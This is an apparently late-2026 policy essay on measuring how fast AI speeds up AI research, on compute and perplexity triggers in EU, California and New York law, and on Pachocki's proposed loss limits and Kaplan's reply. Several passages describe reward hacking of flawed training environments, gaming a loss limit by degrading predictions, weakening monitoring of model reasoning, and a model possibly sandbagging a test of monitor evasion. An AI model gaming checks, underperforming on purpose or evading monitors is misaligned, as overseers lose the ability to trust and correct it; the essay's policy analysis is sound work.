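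The share of code that AI writes does not show how much it speeds up research. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. But if coding took up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the speed of research. In a LessWrong post about Anthropic's figures, Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even the amount of code only up to a limit. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. A commenter on the post said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

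The other two measures matter because AI could produce more work than people can check, and because a company can move its computing power quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the following week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. Slowing one project may therefore barely slow the company's research as a whole.

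METR has made the most detailed outside attempt to measure the overall effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

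The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

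Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

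Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in how much researchers get done. Models improve partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the research rate with the same computing power requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done.

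Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of such gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

The assessment sharply changed some forecasts. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team had given median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. They also estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the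 chance of that figure at less than 4 per cent. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts, so the forecasts are not independent confirmation of the report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, because people at the companies had been saying much the same for months. He highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return would stop research from accelerating further. That finding would directly answer the compute objection, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks too.

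OpenAI's own figures measure how its researchers work more than how fast its models improve. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This counts running time, and an agent can run all day without finding anything. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) nevertheless described it as more than three days of research output. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

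OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI warned that the least automated tasks will increasingly hold research back, and that limited compute may as well.

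Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on the same day. Based on internal results, he had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he said OpenAI had concentrated its research on reaching it. He did not think that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the field as a whole, especially in the short term. He thought the hard part was keeping people involved in the process. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to see what they are doing, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less dependable. He hoped that companies would often slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. Pachocki has a commercial interest in making OpenAI's technology look powerful, but his admission that its main monitoring method is weakening does little to promote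 it.

### What counts as automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for automated research into their safety frameworks, which specify the abilities that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's latest Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. As Cotra describes it, the policy compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. A model reaches the threshold when progress is twice that rate, or Anthropic expects it to be, and automation, rather than growth in compute or other resources, is a plausible cause.

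OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each have two thresholds. The table uses the wording from OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Would a doubled pace be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "dramatic acceleration" | Progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Yes, if AI is a plausible cause |
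| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Very probably |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Probably, but "substantially" has no number |
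| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully replace any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost | No |

The companies therefore measure different things. If AI doubled the rate of progress at all three, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, but OpenAI would be well short of its highest one, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Tests of ability and tests of speed can also give different results. AI might be able to replace a research team while a shortage of chips kept progress at its old rate, or it might double the rate while people still made all the important decisions.

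Whether a company reaches its threshold also depends on which earlier period it uses for comparison. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little. OpenAI uses 2024, and Anthropic uses the fastest sustained period before AI made much difference. A company that chose a slow year would reach its threshold sooner, while one that kept updating the comparison period might never reach it, however fast its research became.

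### An early sign that outsiders can barely see

Faster AI research gives a much earlier warning than economic change, because AI companies can use their newest models at once. In autumn 2026, METR reported that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, while US productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. The criterion could also produce a false alarm, because faster research need not lead quickly to large effects elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles in the outside world to remain even if AI improves itself. But officials who need several years to prepare may find an early but sometimes wrong sign more useful than growth figures that arrive too late.

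The larger difficulty is that most of the evidence is inside the companies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2 and probably too high, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

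In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later said in the documents it filed for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold.

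Better access would not fully settle such disputes. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and a threshold of two is near the middle of that range. The index also measures well-specified tasks, where AI is improving fastest. AI's judgement about what to study might be improving more slowly, and no benchmark measures it well.

Doubled speed is also different from a feedback loop, in which the rate of progress keeps rising. If AI progress settled at twice its old rate, institutions would have half as long to adapt to each change, which would be difficult but perhaps manageable, and less alarming than a feedback loop. A single measurement cannot distinguish between the two, so regulators would need to repeat the same measurement every few months, using the same starting point. A tentative comparison comes from one version of Lifland and colleagues' model, in which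 AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. If both figures are right, AI's contribution is growing quickly, but the earlier one is an assumption and the later one rests partly on redacted evidence.

Even a rising rate would not show who is directing the research. Agents could write all of a company's code and run all its experiments while people still chose the questions and decided which results to believe. OpenAI says it works this way now, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at exactly those decisions. A company could test how much people still contribute by letting agents choose the experiments on some projects and people on others, then comparing the results. Once the projects where agents chose did consistently better, human researchers would no longer determine how fast the research advances, even if they still approved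 every decision.

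## Training compute and prediction loss as measurable triggers

Companies keep most of the evidence about the pace of AI research to themselves, so legislators can't base a law on it. They need a number that a developer can report and an inspector can check, preferably before anyone uses the model. The two main candidates are training compute and prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

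Training compute and prediction loss are attractive triggers because developers can measure them early. A developer chooses the size of a model and the amount of training text in advance, so it can calculate the compute before training starts. It can then follow the loss throughout pretraining and stop if the loss falls below an agreed level. Economic statistics arrive years late, and ability tests have to wait until the model exists, when thieves can already steal it and the developer's staff may already be using it.

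Both numbers are proxies, as a thermometer reading is for a fever. Nobody defines transformative AI by how many multiplications went into it.

### Counting the operations

A simple formula estimates the compute used in pretraining:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

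Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training run of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 69 days on 16,000 chips that each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. A company would find it hard to hide such a run from its chip supplier or electricity company, which is another reason legislators like compute as a trigger.

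| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force | Almost four times the threshold |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | In force | 38 per cent of the threshold |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 38 per cent of the threshold |

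The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and are enforceable from August 2026, according to the European Parliament's guide to the timetable, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

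California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have to publish a full safety framework. The revenue test spares universities and small firms the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure how powerful a developer's model is. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a model as powerful as any of its rivals' and avoid the strictest duties.

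The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones because legislators on each side made different choices about how many companies they were willing to burden, not because of any scientific finding.

### Cheaper training and longer reasoning

A fixed threshold relies on a given amount of compute producing a given level of ability, but that relationship keeps changing. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to the 37 billion parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat that model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report.

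If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Models as capable as the ones California's legislators had in mind would then fall below the state's threshold. As companies' budgets grow, more unremarkable models will also pass 10^25. A threshold that nobody revises can therefore produce missed crossings and false alarms at the same time.

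A second gap is that none of the thresholds in the table count compute used after training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition, and extra compute at run time to slower, more methodical thought. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first wrote out 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may make the answer much better.

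Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in the US, Europe, Britain and China are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the way to more advanced AI. Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Pretraining improved rapidly in 2026, but companies also kept using other ways of advancing AI, so regulators now have to watch both.

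### Loss and perplexity

Prediction loss avoids one weakness of compute, because it measures what training achieved, however cheaply. The calculation is short. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 1/4. It then gives "like" a probability of 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

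- "really": −ln(1/4) = 1.39
- "like": −ln(1/2) = 0.69
- "chocolate": −ln(1/8) = 2.08

The average, 1.39, is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is its exponential, here e^1.39, or about 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Developers calculate the loss on text held out of the training data, so that the model can't have memorised it.

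A good predictor is also a good compressor. A computer can store a word in one bit if the predictor gave it a probability of 1/2, and in two bits if the probability was 1/4, so better predictions produce smaller files. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats this link as the key to recent AI and says that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

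### Pachocki's common limits

In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, by a standard they had set in advance. One possible milestone is a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning, a current practice that Pachocki expects to become less useful.

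Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date. Altman immediately endorsed the idea, and a week later he and Brockman included it in a wider proposal.

OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models with the essay, reporting them as "log-perplexity", another name for the loss. The losses and descriptions in the table come from a summary of the essay, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The two middle columns are calculated from the loss. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

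| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability (per cent) | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50 to 51 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The first chatbots and a model that does original mathematics are only ten percentage points apart. One likely reason is that most tokens, such as the bracket that closes a line of code, are easy for any model, and the gains come from a small number of hard ones. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal, but nobody can predict which abilities they will bring. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities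 would appear at which loss.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu for estimating, from a model's loss, how much of its text can pass as human. The method compares the model's loss with the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Suppose the model's loss is 0.01 above that floor. Each token it writes gives an ideal judge, on average, 0.01 units of evidence that the author is a machine. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 units, and so must read about 460 tokens. Halving the gap doubles the length of text that can pass as human.

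Liu calculated that a GPT able to write humanlike scientific papers in this way would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Less than three years later, models were proving famous conjectures for a tiny fraction of that. The calculation was for humanlike writing, which a useful proof doesn't require, and it left out reinforcement learning.

### The steep fall since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one. If the new trend holds, developers have very little time to agree on a limit above the range that worries Pachocki.

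The trend may not hold. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. Brockman described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If OpenAI applied all that research at once, with computing power it had not yet used for larger runs, the loss would drop steeply and then resume a slower decline. gw admits this is unproven but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

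Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) and doubts that Ord is right, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test text also comes from OpenAI's codebase. A company that put more code into its training mix would lower its loss on such text without improving the model equally at everything else.

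Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That chart would help show how much of OpenAI's gains came from more chips and how much came from better methods. A compute threshold misses the gains from better methods.

Measures of ability stayed on trend when the loss departed from its trend. METR has since suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

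Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, as companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved in that period, so a regulator who tracked only loss would have missed the speed-up. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

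The index also warrants caution. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI, argues that neither ability indices nor prediction loss has a natural scale, so equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability. It also suggests that the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact of how researchers build such measures.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

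However, Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, lists the figures.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
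| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, a reasoning model, scores far higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had already conceded that written reasoning does not lower a model's loss. All these models, however, date from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning was producing most of the gains at OpenAI. Over the longer period from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026, loss and ability have improved together. But a limit has to separate models that are close to each other, and loss can rank those models in the wrong order.

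A compute trigger can capture fine-tuning and reinforcement learning better than a prediction-loss trigger can. California counts the operations used for both towards its threshold, so enough of this training can push a model over it even if the loss never changes.

### Different scales and easy cheating

Two companies' losses are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own code, so according to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. The companies also cut text into different tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and each has a total loss of 120 on it. If one company cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other cuts it into 150, the models' losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8.

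Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But testers would also need a common test text, and the choice would favour some companies, because a model trained mainly on code, for example, will do well on code.

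Kaplan's second drawback is deliberate cheating. To stay under a compute threshold, a developer has to use less compute or conceal some of it, but staying above a loss limit only requires making the model slightly worse at predicting the test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z".

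Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 200 of the test text contains a "z", and that the altered model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each one has a loss of 20.7, which adds about 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would measure at 0.86, close to GPT-4.5's loss, and could still do nearly everything it did before.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known set of text. Outside testers could make cheating harder by choosing fresh text for every test and looking for strange gaps like the missing "z". A voluntary agreement in which each company grades itself would lack this protection.

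### Where a limit would push developers

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that honest companies, if they may not lower the loss further, will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In reinforcement learning, the developer builds practice tasks with automatic graders, known as environments, and if a grader has a flaw, training rewards the model for exploiting it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Anthropic has thousands of these environments and some evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents.

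Companies could also use the waiting time to improve their training methods, as Lorica notes. Models' abilities might then jump when the limit was lifted or when one company broke it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, considers this a basic flaw in any limit on what models can do. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because that also slows the discovery of new methods. Such a cap would differ from the compute thresholds in today's laws, which require developers to take precautions but don't limit how much compute they use.

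Kaplan wants developers to keep tracking loss but to add three other measures:

- the overall ability of the finished model;
- how well the model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These measures are closer to what people fear, and each covers something that loss leaves out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already released some data related to the third in September. But these measures lack much of the advantage of loss. Nobody can test a model's final ability before it is finished, and METR's work at Anthropic has shown that estimates of research speed can differ widely. A model might also deliberately perform badly in a test of whether it can evade monitors.

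Most outside commentators want to use loss as one measure among several. Ajeya Cotra, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity natural to track and to set limits on. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture" but is highly useful. He cites a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity over compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

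Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They support it but rank it below other ways of slowing AI down. They also list four difficulties that Pachocki raises in the essay: loss is hard to compare across companies, it isn't linked to tests that people can act on, progress also happens outside pretraining, and the lowest possible loss is unknown.

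The floor is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of variable name. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove about an eighth. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so nobody can tell how much further the loss could fall.

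### Using the number

Whether such a rough proxy is good enough depends on what happens when a model reaches the trigger. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a two-week examination by outside testers, but a ban on training needs much stronger evidence than a loss of 0.70 or a compute total of 10^26.

Regulators can combine several triggers and review a model as soon as it meets any one of them. Compute figures are available before training, loss figures during it, and ability scores afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 would not have triggered the EU's compute threshold, and o3 would not have triggered a loss limit of 0.89, but a suitable test of ability could have identified both. Each added trigger also brings more false alarms, which is tolerable as long as each one leads only to a review.

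Even together, training compute and prediction loss cannot establish that AI has become transformative, because that also depends on who uses a model, what they connect it to and how well they can supervise it. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was trained with almost four times the compute set as the EU's threshold. Anyone can download it, yet the economy has changed little since its release.

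## Whether present AI being ordinary justifies building more of it

The release of a model like Llama 3.1 405B has changed very little. OpenAI's statement of 6 November 2025 is useful for testing whether this means companies should keep building stronger models under much the same rules, because it directly connects the idea of normal technology with how much regulation AI should face.

OpenAI described two schools of thought. The first expects AI to develop as the printing press and the internet did, with time for people to adapt. The second expects superintelligence to arrive and spread faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI thought the first school roughly fit AI "at around today's capability levels". It concluded that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of existing technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and certainly not a different law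 in each of the 50 US states. For superintelligence, it thought companies would probably have to work closely with the governments of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

OpenAI meant the light rules for the systems of late 2025, not as permission for companies to build whatever they like. In the same statement, it called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It also raised the possibility that the whole field might slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Pachocki now strongly expects that progress could continue that far, so by OpenAI's own standard, whether to slow down is now a question to consider.

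To get from "present AI is ordinary" to "companies may go on building", someone needs a longer argument:

1. Present AI is an ordinary technology.
2. An ordinary technology needs only ordinary rules.
3. Society can judge the building of the next systems separately from what those systems lead to.
4. People will notice when AI stops being ordinary, early enough to change the rules.

If all four premises are true, development may continue under ordinary rules. But even if each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41 per cent.

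### What "today's capability levels" covers

"Today" in OpenAI's statement was 6 November 2025, when OpenAI said AI could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour. A year later, the longest time horizon of a public model was 27 hours. OpenAI also expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, though it said it could be wrong. Ten months after the statement, one of its unreleased models solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had better information than almost anyone, but its forecast was still more than a year too slow.

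Computer security changed even sooner. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public (Digital Watch, *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*). Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company at first gave access only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Anthony Grieco, security chief at the networking company Cisco, one of the participants, as saying that AI capabilities had "crossed a threshold". Cisco sells security products, so Grieco has some interest in raising alarm.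 But Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, and it clearly did not think that this one should "diffuse everywhere", as OpenAI had recommended for the AI of five months earlier.

AI's effect on society changes even if its level of ability stays the same, because that ability gets cheaper. OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling 40-fold a year. At that rate, a criminal whose budget paid for one automated attack in November 2025 could pay for 40 a year later.

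Some people may read "today" as whatever day it happens to be. They would then count every new model as present AI as soon as it came out, and apply to it a verdict that OpenAI reached about weaker systems. The practice of reserving strict rules for later models predates OpenAI's statement. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how Altman proposed licences to the US Congress but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today". The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated that year likewise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. Companies have long since built such models, so officials should ask whether the rules meant for future models now apply.

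Growth and employment figures from late 2026 still fit the view that AI is an ordinary technology. But the judgement of November 2025 was about systems now well behind the frontier, and somebody has to make it again for current systems.

### Ordinary rules can be strict

Many ordinary technologies face demanding rules. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor give both examples in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and write that governments "can and must" regulate new uses of AI that have serious consequences. Someone who wants minimal regulation therefore has to show that existing law already deals with the harms, not just that AI is a normal technology.

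Rules do not always slow a technology down. Small drones spread quickly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear requirements for them in 2016, and a 2000 law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain what would make a rule extraordinary. They name three features:

- it restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen;
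- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs. A law requiring outside tests before a company releases a powerful model would have the first two features, but a legislature would have debated and passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release tests low on their scale and call US export controls on chips a modest intervention. So the premise that ordinary technology needs only ordinary rules is most plausible when ordinary rules include a good deal of regulation, and it does not imply OpenAI's "minimal additional" burdens.

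### Using a model and training the next one

OpenAI's statement is about spreading the technology that existed at the time, and has little about training stronger models, which is a separate decision. A hospital that wants a 2025 model to draft letters to patients can look at how that model has performed elsewhere. There is no such record for a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company trains it because they expect it to do things that earlier models can't.

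Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on use because they think benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. They are right about many harms. For example, a biased recruitment program hurts nobody until an employer uses it. Their reasoning is weaker for a model that speeds up AI research, because the developer can use it internally before outsiders know it exists. It is also weaker for a model that thieves could copy, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want society to prepare for such a theft.

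Money and competition also connect the use of AI to its training. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that the main effects of ChatGPT's release were indirect. The release set off a surge of interest and spending across the industry, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. A release can also help rivals copy a model, and can get the industry into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

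A government can attach conditions to training the next AI model without restricting existing uses, such as a hospital's use of current models. The good record of present models is the best argument for letting people use them, but it provides only limited support for building their successors, which people have to judge by what they might do.

### Whether people will notice in time

Officials cannot notice a change in a model they have never heard of. Even if they know about a model, they may be unable to test it. Anthropic, for example, at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI also had an internal model that was solving open mathematical problems, and *AI 162 visions of Mythos* mentions three of those problems. If companies keep such results to themselves, outsiders will go on judging AI by older and weaker models.

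Forecasts could give officials time to prepare, but recent ones mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from a panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
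|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
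| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

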